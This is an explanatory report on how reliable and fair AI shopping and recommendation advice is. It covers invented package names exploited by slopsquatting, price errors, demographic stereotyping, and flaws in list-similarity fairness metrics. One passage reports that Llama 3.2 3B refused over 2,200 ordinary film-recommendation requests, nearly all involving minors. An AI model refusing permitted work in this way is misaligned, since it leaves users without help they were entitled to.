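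The same 104 invented package names appeared in the output of all five models. More than half differ from a real package's name by one character. Churilov suggests that the models learned from the same tutorials, which often call a package by an informal name, or that they apply the same naming conventions too broadly.

Anyone can register a package name that a model has invented, just as they can with the name of an invented shop. If someone publishes malicious code under that name, a programmer who trusts the model's suggestion will install it. Security researchers call this attack slopsquatting. If several models invent the same name, the attack could reach users of all of them.

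Only 25 of 2,282 invented names (about 1%) were in a registry roughly six months later. Churilov had accidentally made the list of shared names public at the start of that period, but those names were not registered at a higher rate than the others (1 of 104, against 24 of 2,178). The groups are small, so only a large effect would have shown up. One of the 25 packages carried malware, and npm removed it. Churilov did not inspect the contents of most of the others, and some may belong to researchers or defenders who reserved a name to protect it. The study does not report how many programmers installed a harmful package.

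The models also suggested at least 23 package names that had hosted malware before the tests and that the registries had since taken down. A model may have learned these names from real text, because the packages once existed.

A registry lookup can confirm that a package exists, but not that it is safe or is the one the programmer needs. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, combined a lookup with a classifier that judges packages by features such as the number of people who maintain them. Their system flagged 179 package names in code from two Llama models. About half were not in the registry. The rest were registered, so a lookup alone would have passed them. A flag from the classifier does not prove that a package is harmful, since a legitimate project may have only one maintainer. The researchers designed about a third of their 300 prompts to provoke bad suggestions, so the counts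 are a poor guide to ordinary use.

### Prices and other facts about real products

Most shopping advice concerns products that exist, so the question is whether the model describes them correctly. In September 2026, Product.ai published a study of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity. According to The News International's *Can you trust AI chatbots with your holiday shopping?* (2026), the firm asked the free and paid versions of each chatbot 220 questions, five times each, about products such as laptops, mattresses and sunscreen, and collected 8,794 answers. It found a repeatable factual conflict, meaning a contradiction in an easily checked detail, on 86% of the questions. Product.ai is a startup whose business is checking product claims against evidence, so it gains if shoppers distrust chatbots.

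Cawley (2026), in *Study*, misreported this as AI models being wrong 86% of the time. The 86% is the share of questions with a repeatable conflict, and each question had about 40 answers, five from each of eight services. If seven services give the correct price of a laptop every time and the eighth gives the same wrong price every time, the question has a repeatable conflict, but only 5 of its 40 answers, or 12.5%, are wrong.

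Conflicts can be common even if each service is usually right. If each of eight services gives the correct price 85% of the time, and their errors are independent, all eight will be right on only 27% of the questions (0.85⁸). Answers with more details have more chances to contradict each other, which may be why questions that compared two products produced conflicts 97% of the time, against 75% for simple factual questions. The measure also misses errors that all eight services share, such as the same outdated price.

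Product.ai did check the 913 answers that gave a verifiable price, and 85% matched the current listed price. When a price was wrong, the median error was $300. Cawley quotes the firm's researchers as saying there was "almost no middle ground between exactly right and badly wrong". Some of the wrong answers may have given the price of another size or model, but Product.ai's figures do not establish the cause. Errors of this size in 15% of prices are a serious problem for shoppers, but this result is very different from 86%.

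The News International reports rates of "costly errors" ranging from 14% for the paid version of Perplexity to 56% for the free version of Gemini. The article does not define a costly error or give the denominator for the rates, so they can't be compared with the 85%. The free version of Gemini also contradicted itself on 29% of the questions, so a shopper who asked twice could get different answers.

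Two conflicting prices can both be right. Southern (2026), in *Google AI Mode Prices Differ From Product Carousel For Same Items*, reports that Google's AI search and its ordinary results often list different sellers for the same product. The News International's *Your AI shopping assistant may be quoting prices stores never posted* (2026) describes a test by BeSeenByAI, a company that helps websites appear in chatbots' answers. BeSeenByAI asked ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity, all with web search on, what 136 companies charge, then examined the disagreements by hand. The chatbots gave different numbers for 38 companies, 39% of those where a comparison was possible. In 17 cases they quoted different plans or billing periods, and in 4 the figures were effectively the same. Only 10 cases involved a wrong number for the right company. Another 6 involved a different business with the same name,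 and the last was an error in BeSeenByAI's own data.

BeSeenByAI had chosen these 136 companies because its software found no price on their websites. The chatbots still stated a price in 78.5% of their answers. For 50 companies whose pages did show a price, the figure was 96.7%, so the chatbots were only somewhat less likely to state a price when the software had found none. They did not necessarily invent these prices. About a third of the answers did not cite the company's own site, and a review site may have had the correct price. Some of the pages also load their prices with a script that simple software doesn't run but an ordinary browser does, so customers would see them.

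A model may be more likely to decline to answer when it has no search tool. *How Accurately Does a Search-Grounded AI Model Quote Software Pricing?*, a page from the price-tracking site CostBench, reports that a model working from memory declined 24 of 40 questions about software prices. With search, it gave the correct monthly price for 89 of 110 products. It gave the correct cost for a whole team, which usually has to be calculated from the listed price, for only 37 of the 110, and its most common error was a made-up total.

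A test like this can't be more accurate than the records it uses. CostBench reviewed the answers that disagreed with its price list and found that the list was wrong in several cases.

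## How assumptions about the user change a model's suggestions

A model can recommend only real films, describe them correctly, and still recommend different films to women and men. Suppose women who ask a chatbot for a film get more romances than men do. One possible cause is that the model learned to associate the word "woman" with romances from its training text. Another is that the model infers a user's gender from other details, such as a mention of yoga, and treats the user as a woman. A third is that women asked for romances more often, in which case a man who sent the same messages would get the same films.

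The first two causes work through the prompt, where even a small cue can change the whole list. If two films are almost equally likely to come first, one word about the user can reverse their order, and the model then generates every later title from a different start to the list.

### One request with different cues

An explicit cue is an attribute the user states. An implicit cue is something from which a model could infer the attribute, such as a name or hobby. Here are some cues that could accompany the request "Recommend five films for tonight".

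| Cue | What the model receives | What else the cue may convey |
|---|---|---|
| Stated identity (explicit) | "I'm a Black woman." | That she thought it relevant |
| Name | A stored note that the user is called Emily | Age, race and nationality |
| Pronoun | "My pronouns are she/her." | Age or politics |
| Dialect | The request in African American English | A different tone and wording |
| Hobby | "I've just taken up clothing design." | An interest that a film could match |
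| Remembered fact | A stored note that the user has a toddler | Who else may be watching |
| Voice | A recording of the request | Accent, age and mood |

If these cues were interchangeable, an auditor could test one and generalize to the rest. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested whether they are, using 14.8 million prompts that asked three models for medical, salary and legal advice. The prompts signaled race through a name, a dialect, an earlier conversation or a stored note that stated it. For each question, the researchers measured how far each cue shifted the answer from the one given without a cue, then correlated the shifts across cues.

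The same cue produced shifts that correlated at about 0.98 between Black and white users, while different cues for the same racial group produced shifts that correlated at about 0.66, so the type of cue mattered more than the group. Part of the 0.98 may come from the presence of any name or earlier conversation, regardless of the user's race. The shifts produced by dialect were the least similar to those from other cues, perhaps because dialect changes the wording of the question itself. GPT-5.2's legal advice appeared to favor Black users under some cues and disfavor them under others.

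A user's name and age can also affect choices that the user did not ask about. In *Biased or Personalized?*, Entezami and Endres (2026) had two models build 800 websites from requests that differed only in the user's name and age. Personal sites for older users were more likely to include a photo gallery, and online shops for women contained fewer files and less JavaScript. The researchers also watched 20 people build sites with their own ChatGPT accounts, which could draw on stored memories. Participants mostly associated personalization with a site's content, and less with its design or code.

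A stored user profile can change a model's answers even when the profile is irrelevant to the question. In *The Personalization Trap* (2025), adding a user profile to memory significantly changed the scores of 11 of 15 models on a test of emotional understanding, and nearly all the affected models did worse.

In *Personalization Without Stereotyping*, Ambilduke, Brun and colleagues (2026) tested eight models that accept speech and found that they gave stereotyped answers to women and elderly speakers. When the researchers replaced the recordings with transcripts that didn't reveal the speaker's gender, some models still slightly preferred answers that fit stereotypes of women, whether the original speaker was a woman or a man. Much of the stereotyping therefore came from the underlying text model, not from a reaction to the voice.

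### What models infer from stereotyped interests

In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) examined how models represent users internally. They constructed 14,000 conversations with three small open models, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. Each simulated user introduced themselves, with or without stating an identity, then asked for six pieces of advice about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits. A typical message was "I am really into {}. Do you have any recommendations?", with an item in the gap. The items were either neutral, such as bread, or stereotypical of a group, such as miso soup for Asian users and beer for men. The 404 stereotypical items came mostly from social science articles and covered age, gender, race and socioeconomic status.

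A language model processes text in layers, each of which represents every token as a long row of numbers. To find out what these numbers contained about the user, the researchers inserted the unfinished sentence "I think the gender of this user is" (or race, age and so on) and recorded the numbers at its end. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict the user's group from those numbers. The training examples were introductions with and without a stated identity, so the probe could also predict "no information". As a second measure, the researchers checked which group's name the model assigned the highest probability as the next word. They also gave the models prompts that might reveal an assumption, such as "Write a story about me attending a cultural festival from my culture."

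When a user stated an identity and then discussed neutral items, the models mostly retained the identity. Llama's probe was still at least 90% accurate at the end of the conversation, though OLMo's fell to 67% for age. The next table covers users who stated no identity. The first number in each cell is for conversations about neutral items, and the second is for those about items stereotypical of the group. An answer counts if it mentions that group and no other.

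| Stereotyped group | Gemma: probe predicts group | Gemma: answers mention group | Llama: probe predicts group | Llama: answers mention group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 7% → 99% | 0% → 0.2% | 0% → 25% | 2% → 26% |
| Hispanic | 0% → 89% | 0% → 1% | 0% → 54% | 0% → 34% |
| Black | 28% → 87% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 13% | 7% → 16% |
| White | 8% → 26% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0.4% → 0.8% |
| Women | 36% → 93% | 20% → 40% | 0.1% → 20% | 18% → 21% |
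| Men | 61% → 72% | 20% → 35% | 0.3% → 11% | 8% → 8% |

The probe's predictions often disagree with the models' answers. Gemma's internal numbers changed greatly after a conversation about stereotypically Asian items, but its answers almost never mentioned Asian people. Counting only the answers that name a group can miss an assumption, such as when a model writes a story about Lunar New Year without mentioning Asian people. The probe can also be wrong. It classified every user in Gemma's neutral conversations as a child, probably because six rounds of talk about bread and water differ from the short introductions the researchers trained it on. Asking a chatbot what it has assumed is a poor test too, because the models almost never named the stereotyped group when users asked, "What is my race?"

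Stating an identity reduced the effect of stereotypes but did not always override them. When a user said he was a man and then asked about six stereotypically female items, Gemma's probe classified him as male 56% of the time, compared with nearly 100% after neutral items. Gemma's answers referred only to women 8.6% of the time, up from 0.6%. For non-binary users who discussed the same items, that rate rose from 13.5% to 26.3%. Llama mostly retained a stated race, but its probe classified 39% of women with stereotypically male interests as men.

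The researchers then changed the internal numbers directly, a technique called steering. If h is the row of numbers at some layer and w is the set of weights that the probe uses to recognize a group, steering replaces h with

h + N × w

where N sets the strength. They did this at ten of the later layers while the model answered the test questions. When they steered toward the identity that the user had stated, its name became the most probable one in over 77% of the conversations with conflicting stereotypes, and in all of them for many groups. If N was too large, the answer consisted of nothing but the group's name. Steering toward "no information" generally failed, and answers mentioned the stereotyped group even more often. The successful case shows that these numbers can influence what the model writes. It does not show how much they influence ordinary recommendations, since adding a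 strong signal for "woman" could make a model write about women in any context.

In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) asked five models to recommend five films at the end of matched pairs of conversations, one with implicit cues about the user and one without. Cues associated with Black users and with children changed the recommendations of all five models, while cues associated with white users changed none. The models always produced the most probable token, so random sampling did not cause the differences. In the cases with the clearest changes, conversations that altered a model's internal numbers more also altered its recommendations more. In one model, Qwen3-8B, removing the part of those numbers associated with race reduced the share of race-associated films by up to 13 percentage points, while removing a random part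 had almost no effect.

Even this does not prove that the models inferred who the user was. A mention of Kwanzaa could lead to films about Black families simply because the two topics occur together in the training text. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot show whether a model was continuing the topic or making an assumption about the user.

### When the system knows only demographic facts

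A conventional recommender has no viewing history for a new user, a problem known as cold start. A language model can still produce a personalized list if the service includes the user's age, gender or nationality in the prompt. Every simulated user makes the same request, so any consistent difference between groups must come from what the model associates with the stated identity.

In *Revealing Potential Biases in LLM-Based Recommender Systems in the Cold Start Setting*, Andre, Dyer and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark that gives models a list of 500 films, songs or colleges and asks for the best 20 for a particular user. The user is either described by a single attribute, such as "a girl", or neutral, with no attributes. The researchers ran each condition five times and compared the resulting lists with the neutral list. Their main score is the share of distinct items across the two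 lists that appear on only one of them, so it is 0 when the lists contain the same items and 1 when they have none in common. Google's Gemma 3 4B averaged 0.55 for films, or about 12 shared films out of 20, and 0.27 for songs, or about 17 out of 20. Some of this difference may be ordinary variation between runs, but the researchers do not report how much two neutral lists differ from each other.

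Action films made up 35% of the neutral user's list, 40.5% for "a boy" and 32% for "a male", but only 18% for "a female" and 14.8% for "a girl". Out of 20 films, a girl got about three action films and a boy about eight. The drop for girls and women is much larger than the difference between "boy" and "male", so wording alone is unlikely to explain it.

A larger model was not necessarily less sensitive. The 4-billion-parameter Gemma scored lower on films and songs than the 12-billion version, which may have followed the attribute more closely. The 1-billion version scored highest on those lists, partly because it did the task poorly and sometimes suggested titles outside the 500, so a high score can reflect poor performance as well as stereotyping.

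When the prompt added that the user was an action movie fan, the lists for different groups became more similar, especially for "a girl". Andre and colleagues conclude that information about taste reduces reliance on stereotypes. That is plausible, but mentioning action movies also narrows everyone's choices to that genre, which would make the lists overlap more even if the model's stereotypes were just as strong.

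### An audit of travel recommendations

*Destination (Un)Known* (Andreev, Kosmas and colleagues, 2025) tested free generation with somewhat richer profiles. Its 216 simulated travelers combined eight countries of origin, three ages, three genders and three interests. Each traveler gave their age, gender and country and asked ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 for five destinations. A second request added an interest (beaches, cultural heritage or wildlife), and a third asked for five more destinations. This produced up to 6,480 recommendations.

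To compare two groups, the researchers calculated each country's share of the recommendations and combined the differences into a symmetric KL divergence. In its usual form, where p and q are a country's shares for the two groups, this is

Σ (p − q) × ln(p ÷ q)

with the sum taken over all countries. It is zero if the shares are identical and has no upper limit.

| Groups compared | ChatGPT | DeepSeek |
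|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 1.26 | 1.47 |
| Women and non-binary people | 4.87 | 8.77 |
| Men and non-binary people | 3.96 | 5.90 |
| Ages 25 and 65 | 3.40 | 2.97 |

Both models treated non-binary travelers most differently, but the size of the gap is hard to interpret because a few rarely recommended countries can make the divergence large. A country that makes up 5% of one group's recommendations and 2.5% of the other's adds 0.017 to the divergence. If the second group never gets that country, and the calculation replaces the zero with 0.01%, the country adds 0.31, or 18 times as much.

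Travelers mentioned their interest only in the second request, so the first request was identical within each group of three travelers. Comparing the lists each group received would have shown how much the answers vary by chance, but the results do not include this comparison.

Countries with higher scores on an index of LGBTI acceptance tended to appear more often in the models' recommendations to non-binary travelers, with correlations of 0.37 for ChatGPT and 0.42 for DeepSeek. Andreev and colleagues interpret this as protective. But they report the correlation only for non-binary travelers, and popular destinations such as Spain and Iceland may be just as common in other travelers' lists.

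The two models also made different assumptions about the same people. Of DeepSeek's recommendations for American travelers, 59% were domestic, compared with 4% of ChatGPT's. For Indian travelers, the figures were 85% and 93%. The travelers had said nothing about wanting to stay in their own country.

### Familiar items and early positions

A reranker can disadvantage a group without using any information about the user. Suppose a streaming service has four times as many male users as female ones and sorts 50 candidate films by overall popularity before a model reranks them. Films that mostly women like will tend to be in the lower half. If the model favors early candidates, as Jiang and colleagues found, women will miss more of the films they would have chosen than men will.

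A counterfactual audit would not detect this, because changing "man" to "woman" leaves the order of the candidates unchanged. A fixed order can even hide stereotyping, since a preference for early candidates makes everyone's lists more alike. Position has no systematic effect on groups if the service shuffles the candidates without regard to who likes them. Ambilduke and colleagues accounted for position in their multiple-choice tests by averaging the results over every possible order of the answers. Fifty films have about 3 × 10⁶⁴ possible orders, so a reranker can only be tested on a random sample of them.

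A preference for familiar items affects groups unequally when the training text covers some groups' favorites better than others'. In the cold-start benchmark, 91.3% of the films that Gemma 3 12B chose for the neutral user were Western. The share was 94% for "an American", 48% for "a Chinese" and 22% for "a Japanese", so stating a nationality would change the list much more for a Japanese user than for an American one. The share for "an African" was 96%, higher than for the neutral user, which the researchers consider anomalous.

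These figures do not show how much of the pattern comes from the model. The candidates were highly rated films from an online database, and the researchers do not report how many were Western. If 90% were Western, random selection would give a figure close to 91.3%. If the list contained hardly any African films, no reranker could have recommended many.

### Differences in what people ask

The stereotyped conversations in these experiments contain far more clues than most real ones. Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, therefore used real people's conversations with chatbots. They asked a much larger model, Kimi K2.6, to infer seven attributes of each user from a single conversation. Only its inferences about gender and English proficiency were more accurate than always choosing the most common group. A chatbot with months of stored conversations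 might do better.

The researchers then added identical advice questions to the end of real conversations and compared the answers from three smaller models. Recommended salaries differed by at most $571 between demographic groups, but by up to $20,000 between individual conversations. The conversation's topic was generally the best predictor of the answer: salaries were higher after a conversation about luxury travel and lower after one about looking for a job. This helps explain why younger people, who discussed job searches more often, got slightly lower figures, and a model could produce that gap without inferring anyone's age.

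Film recommendations could differ between groups in the same way if the groups discuss different topics beforehand, though Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues did not test this. A counterfactual audit would miss such a difference because it uses the same conversation for every group. However, when the researchers included topic in their statistical analysis, the influence of demographic attributes typically fell by only about 14%, so most of the small association between group and advice remained.

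## Measuring fairness by comparing recommendation lists

Many audits of film and music recommendations follow a test called FaiRLLM, short for "Fairness of Recommendation via LLM". *Is ChatGPT Fair for Recommendation?* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2023) introduced the test. Older fairness tests often need the score that a recommender gives each item in a fixed catalog, but a chatbot returns only a list of titles, so the researchers designed FaiRLLM to compare lists.

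Zhang and colleagues wrote prompts in which a user claims to be a fan of a certain singer or director and asks ChatGPT for 20 songs or films. The neutral prompt says nothing else about the user, while a sensitive prompt adds one attribute, as in "I am a female fan of". The prompts covered 500 popular singers, 500 directors and eight attributes: age, continent, country, gender, occupation, physique, race and religion. The researchers measured how similar each group's list was to the neutral list for the same singer or director, then averaged the results for each group. By this method, a model is fair if every group has about the same average.

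The reasoning is that users who keep their identity private receive the neutral list. If that list is closer to the one ChatGPT gives an American fan than to the one it gives an African fan, Zhang and colleagues consider African users disadvantaged. This depends on the list for "an African fan" reflecting what African fans want, but that list may rest on a stereotype. The neutral list may also favor some users' tastes.

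### Similarity between two lists

Suppose a chatbot gives the neutral list below to a user who has not stated a gender, and one of the other two lists to a woman.

| Rank | Neutral list | Woman's list, version A | Woman's list, version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *Alien* | *Arrival* | *Titanic* |
| 2 | *Arrival* | *Alien* | *Amélie* |
| 3 | *Moon* | *Titanic* | *Arrival* |
| 4 | *Gravity* | *Moon* | *Alien* |
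| 5 | *Solaris* | *Amélie* | *Moon* |

FaiRLLM has three measures of similarity, each running from 0 to 1. Jaccard similarity is the number of titles on both lists divided by the number of different titles across the two. If R is the neutral list and Rₐ the list for group a,

Jaccard = |R ∩ Rₐ| ÷ |R ∪ Rₐ|

Each version of the woman's list shares three titles with the neutral list. Combined with the neutral list, each version gives 5 + 5 − 3 = 7 different titles, so both versions have a Jaccard similarity of 3/7, or about 0.43. The order of the titles doesn't affect the score.

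SERP*, which Zhang and colleagues adapted from a measure of misinformation in search results, gives more weight to titles near the top of the group's list. A title at rank r earns K − r + 1 points if it is also on the neutral list, and the total is divided by the highest possible score:

SERP* = Σ (K − r + 1) ÷ [K(K + 1)/2], summed over the shared titles

In version A, the shared films are at ranks 1, 2 and 4, so they earn 5 + 4 + 2 = 11 of 15 points, or 0.73. In version B, they are at ranks 3, 4 and 5 and earn 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 points, or 0.40.

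PRAG* compares the order of pairs of titles on the group's list and the neutral list. When title u comes before title v on the group's list, the pair counts if u is also on the neutral list and v either comes later there or is missing.

PRAG* = (number of pairs that count) ÷ [K(K − 1)/2]

Version A's PRAG* score is 7 out of 10 pairs, or 0.70, and version B's is 2 out of 10, or 0.20. Swapping *Arrival* and *Alien* in version A would raise its PRAG* to 0.80 but leave its SERP* unchanged, because SERP* does not depend on a title's position on the neutral list.

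### Differences between groups

Two further numbers describe how much the average similarity s differs among n groups. SNSR, the sensitive-to-neutral similarity range, is the highest average minus the lowest. The V in SNSV stands for variance, but the formula is that of a standard deviation:

SNSR = max(sₐ) − min(sₐ)

SNSV = √[ (1/n) × Σ (sₐ − s̄)² ], where s̄ is the mean of the group averages

If three groups have similarities of 0.60, 0.50 and 0.40, SNSR is 0.20 and SNSV is √(0.02/3), or about 0.08. With two groups, SNSV is half of SNSR.

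The next table gives ChatGPT's Jaccard results for six of the eight attributes. Each range runs from the lowest similarity between a group's list and the neutral list to the highest.

| Attribute | Songs: similarity | Songs: SNSR | Films: similarity | Films: SNSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.74–0.79 | 0.048 | 0.38–0.57 | 0.193 |
| Race | 0.74–0.75 | 0.017 | 0.33–0.49 | 0.166 |
| Continent | 0.74–0.79 | 0.049 | 0.43–0.57 | 0.139 |
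| Gender | 0.76–0.78 | 0.018 | 0.46–0.55 | 0.087 |
| Religion | 0.65–0.71 | 0.055 | 0.34–0.41 | 0.065 |
| Age | 0.77–0.79 | 0.014 | 0.51–0.54 | 0.029 |

Film recommendations changed much more than song recommendations. On lists of 20, a similarity of 0.57 corresponds to about 15 shared films and 0.38 to about 11, so the gap between countries is roughly four films. Among continents, the list for "African" was least like the neutral list. The pattern persisted when the researchers shortened the lists, misspelled the attribute ("Afrian") or wrote the prompts in Chinese.

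The SERP* results are harder to use. The scores for songs are about 0.25, but lists with Jaccard similarities near 0.79 would score above 0.7 under the published formula, so Zhang and colleagues probably used a different scale. The ChatGPT they tested is also long out of date, and most models in the later studies are several generations old, so the results are more useful for understanding the methods than for judging today's chatbots.

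### Low similarity can look fair

A model that replaces the whole list whenever a user mentions any attribute gets a nearly perfect SNSR, because SNSR can't exceed the highest similarity. Suppose one model's similarities for the three groups are 0.60, 0.50 and 0.40, and a second model's are 0.05, 0.04 and 0.03. The second model's SNSR is 0.02 and its SNSV about 0.008, a tenth of the first model's values, which makes it look much fairer. But on lists of 20, it keeps only one or two of the neutral titles for any group, while the first model keeps between 11 and 15. If SNSR is near zero after someone adds a debiasing instruction to the prompt, the reason could also be that the model now replaces most of the neutral titles for every group.

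Results from real models also show the problem. For *HALF*, Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025) took 400 users from the MovieLens film ratings. They gave eight models ten films that each user had rated highly or watched recently, and asked for ten more, once without demographic details (the neutral list) and once for each of 18 combinations of gender, age group and region. The table shows how similar the lists for each age group were to the neutral list, measured by Jaccard similarity, when the models were given recently watched films. The last column is the highest of the three scores minus the lowest.

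| Model | Adults | Seniors | Minors | SNSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.568 | 0.486 | 0.442 | 0.126 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.515 | 0.487 | 0.447 | 0.068 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.437 | 0.427 | 0.380 | 0.057 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.378 | 0.354 | 0.365 | 0.024 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.313 | 0.294 | 0.297 | 0.019 |
| o4-mini | 0.234 | 0.236 | 0.224 | 0.012 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.096 | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.002 |
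| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.067 | 0.063 | 0.001 | 0.066 |

The less of its neutral list a model kept, the fairer it looks by SNSR, except for Llama 3.2 3B. GPT-4.1 kept six or seven of the ten films and o4-mini kept fewer than four, but o4-mini's SNSR is a tenth of GPT-4.1's. Mekky and colleagues instead score models by average similarity, which ranks GPT-4.1 first.

Average similarity has its own problems. Mekky and colleagues do not report how similar two neutral lists from the same model are. Children should sometimes get different films from adults, so a lower score for minors may be appropriate. Llama 3.2 3B refused more than 2,200 requests, 99.4% of them involving minors. Its score for minors was almost zero because an empty answer shares no items with any list.

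### Weighting differences by harm

HALF stands for "Harm-Aware LLM Fairness". Recommendation is one of its nine areas of use, and Mekky and colleagues weight each test by how serious they judge the consequences of bias to be. Tests in medicine, law, hiring and mental health get a weight of 3. Recommendation, education and translation get 2, and news summaries and general chatbots get 1. If w is a test's weight and s the model's score on it, from 0 to 1, the overall score is

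HALF = 100 × Σ (w × s) ÷ Σ w

Mekky and colleagues set the weights by judgment rather than by measuring harm, and they invite users to change them. They gave recommendation a middle weight because its effects build up over time but people can usually find other sources.

The score s depends on which other models are in the comparison. GPT-4.1's average similarity of 0.499 became a recommendation score of 0.77 because the eight models averaged 0.304, with a standard deviation of 0.159. Replacing the three Llama models with stronger ones would lower GPT-4.1's score even if its recommendations stayed the same. Recommendation has only 2 of the 27 points of weight, so it has little effect on the overall score.

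The table in Mekky and colleagues' paper does not support their claim that the weights substantially change the ranking of models. Its column of unweighted scores repeats the result of a single chatbot test for all eight models. Averaging the 12 tests equally gives Claude Sonnet 4 a score of 60.9, almost the same as its weighted 60.7, and the weights reverse the order of only two pairs of models, each with similar scores.

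### Equal distances can hide opposite stereotypes

SNSR can also be zero when a model treats two groups in opposite ways. Suppose the neutral list has five romances and five action films. The model gives women the same five romances plus five new ones, and gives men the same five action films plus five new ones. Each group's list shares 5 titles with the neutral list, out of 15 distinct titles in the two lists combined, so both similarities are 1/3 and SNSR is 0. But women get only romances, men get only action films, and their lists have no titles in common.

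ChatGPT's SNSR of 0.087 for gender doesn't measure how much its film recommendations for women and men differed. An auditor can find this out by comparing the two groups' lists directly or by counting the genres in each, as Andre and colleagues did.

### Random variation can look like bias

SNSR is the difference between the highest and lowest average similarity among groups, so it can't be negative, and chance variation makes it positive even if a model treats all groups alike. This effect grows with the number of groups. Suppose similarity varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 0.2. An average over 500 prompts then has a standard error of 0.2/√500, or about 0.009. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the expected SNSR is about 0.010 for two equally treated groups and 0.024 for seven. An auditor who ranks attributes by SNSR will therefore tend to rank those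 with many groups too high.

This kind of random variation can't explain ChatGPT's largest differences. Even if the scores had a standard deviation of 0.5, the maximum for scores between 0 and 1, the expected SNSR for seven groups would be 0.06. The SNSR for films by country was 0.193. But chance could easily explain the SNSR of 0.003 for songs recommended to fat and thin users.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to avoid random variation by having ChatGPT choose the most probable token at every step. This makes results easier to reproduce, but a company's servers can still return slightly different answers to the same prompt, and ordinary users get randomly sampled answers. The researchers report no repeated runs. Another check would be to add a word that should not matter, such as "left-handed", to the prompt and see how much the list changes.

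Sah, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty and Fairness Awareness in LLM-Based Recommendation Systems*, review research on a related problem, which is how uncertain a model is about its recommendations. A common measure is entropy:

H = −Σ p × log p

Here p is the probability of each possible answer. Entropy is zero if the model always gives the same answer and rises as the probability spreads over more answers. In one study from the review, Kweon and colleagues found that small changes to a prompt could greatly change the recommendations of Llama 3 and GPT models, and that higher entropy was associated with lower accuracy. A sensitive word might therefore greatly change a high-entropy model's list even if the model has no bias toward the group. However, Sah and colleagues report no margins of error for their own fairness scores.

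### The same film under two titles

List comparisons also depend on recognizing when two titles refer to the same item. If two lists contain the same five films but one film appears under a different title in each, exact matching finds four shared titles out of six distinct ones, so the Jaccard similarity falls from 1 to 0.67.

When the prompts were in Chinese, ChatGPT's answers about films randomly mixed Chinese and English titles, and Zhang and colleagues found much lower similarities as a result. Sah and colleagues had the same problem when they asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash for films in French. If the mismatches affect every group equally, they mostly lower the average similarity. But if a model gives "a Chinese fan" more titles in Chinese, the mismatches can create a difference between groups even when the films are the same.

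Invented titles can raise the similarity between two recommendation lists. FaiRLLM does not require a catalog, so a nonexistent film that appears on both lists counts as agreement. Checking titles against a catalog would remove such films, but would also introduce title-matching errors.

### Whether the new list is worse

The most basic objection to comparing lists is that a different list may be just as good, or better. *CFaiRLLM* (Deldjoo and Di Noia, 2024) therefore compared recommendations with what users later watched or listened to. It took 150 users from a film dataset and 150 from a music dataset, and split each user's history by date. Each prompt described ten items from the earlier part, chosen at random, by rating or by recency, and asked for ten recommendations. Some prompts also gave the user's sex, age group or both. The models were GPT-3.5 and one the researchers call "GPT-4.0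 mini".

The researchers first compared the complete lists, as in FaiRLLM. Then they removed every recommendation that was not in the later part of the user's history and compared what remained. For films, with profiles of top-rated items, the Jaccard similarities by sex were:

| Comparison | Men | Women | SNSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete lists | 0.676 | 0.613 | 0.064 |
| Only films in the user's later history | 0.068 | 0.053 | 0.015 |

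SNSR fell in the second comparison because the similarities were about a tenth as large. Deldjoo and Di Noia conclude that this comparison reveals less unfairness, but women's score was 9% lower than men's in the first comparison and 22% lower in the second. With randomly chosen profiles, even the absolute difference was larger in the second comparison, at 0.021 compared with 0.001 in the first.

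The second set of similarities is probably so low because the recommendations rarely included anything from the user's later history. The complete lists had about eight of ten films in common, so most of the successful recommendations should have been on both. An average of 0.06 suggests that most users had no successful recommendations and that the researchers counted these cases as zero. Harmless changes also lower the similarity. If the neutral and sensitive lists each include one film that the user later watches, but not the same film, the similarity is zero even though the lists are equally useful.

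Deldjoo and Di Noia also report that combining sex and age produced the largest differences. Combining them creates six groups rather than two or three, so a larger range is likely by chance alone, and some of the groups were tiny. The reported scores fit a sample of 109 men and 41 women, including 7 teenage girls and 8 women in the oldest group. The largest difference in the second comparison, 0.094, is between those two groups. The older women's score of 0.0125 would result if one of the eight had a similarity of 0.1 and the other seven had zero.

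A more direct test is to ask whether mentioning an attribute makes the recommendations more or less successful. Deldjoo (2024), in *FairEvalLLM*, measured the benefit B of a list by its hit rate, the share of recommendations found in the user's later history, or by the average rank of those hits. He then compared the change for men with the change for women:

ΔB = B(sensitive list) − B(neutral list)

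δ = ΔB(men) − ΔB(women)

If mentioning gender raises men's hit rate by 0.12 and lowers women's by 0.15, δ is 0.27. Unlike SNSR, these changes in hit rate show which group gains and which loses. But two completely different lists count as equally good if their hit rates are equal.

Deldjoo tested ChatGPT with 80 users from each of two datasets, and reports 72 comparisons for films. They covered gender and age, true and deliberately altered attributes, and nine ways of writing the prompt. Only one comparison had a p-value below 0.05, a difference of 0.055 between age groups (p = 0.022). If mentioning gender or age made no difference, chance alone would put about 3.6 of the 72 p-values below 0.05 on average.

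Deldjoo concludes that significant problems are rare, but *A Normative Framework for Benchmarking Consumer Fairness* (Deldjoo and Nazary, 2024) presents the same age result as evidence of a non-random difference. That claim is too strong, given the number of tests. The reported values also fit a split of 73 users in one age group and 7 in the other. With so few users, the tests could also easily miss a real difference, so the study does not establish that mentioning age or gender is harmless.

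When the prompt mentioned no attribute, the difference in hit rate between men and women depended on how Deldjoo described the user. With one worked example and a randomly chosen profile, the hit rate was 0.230 for women and 0.140 for men. With no example and a profile of recent and frequent items, it was 0.170 for women and 0.264 for men. In all nine conditions, the results for old and young users are nearly identical to those for women and men. This is surprising, because age and gender divide the same people differently, and it may indicate an error.

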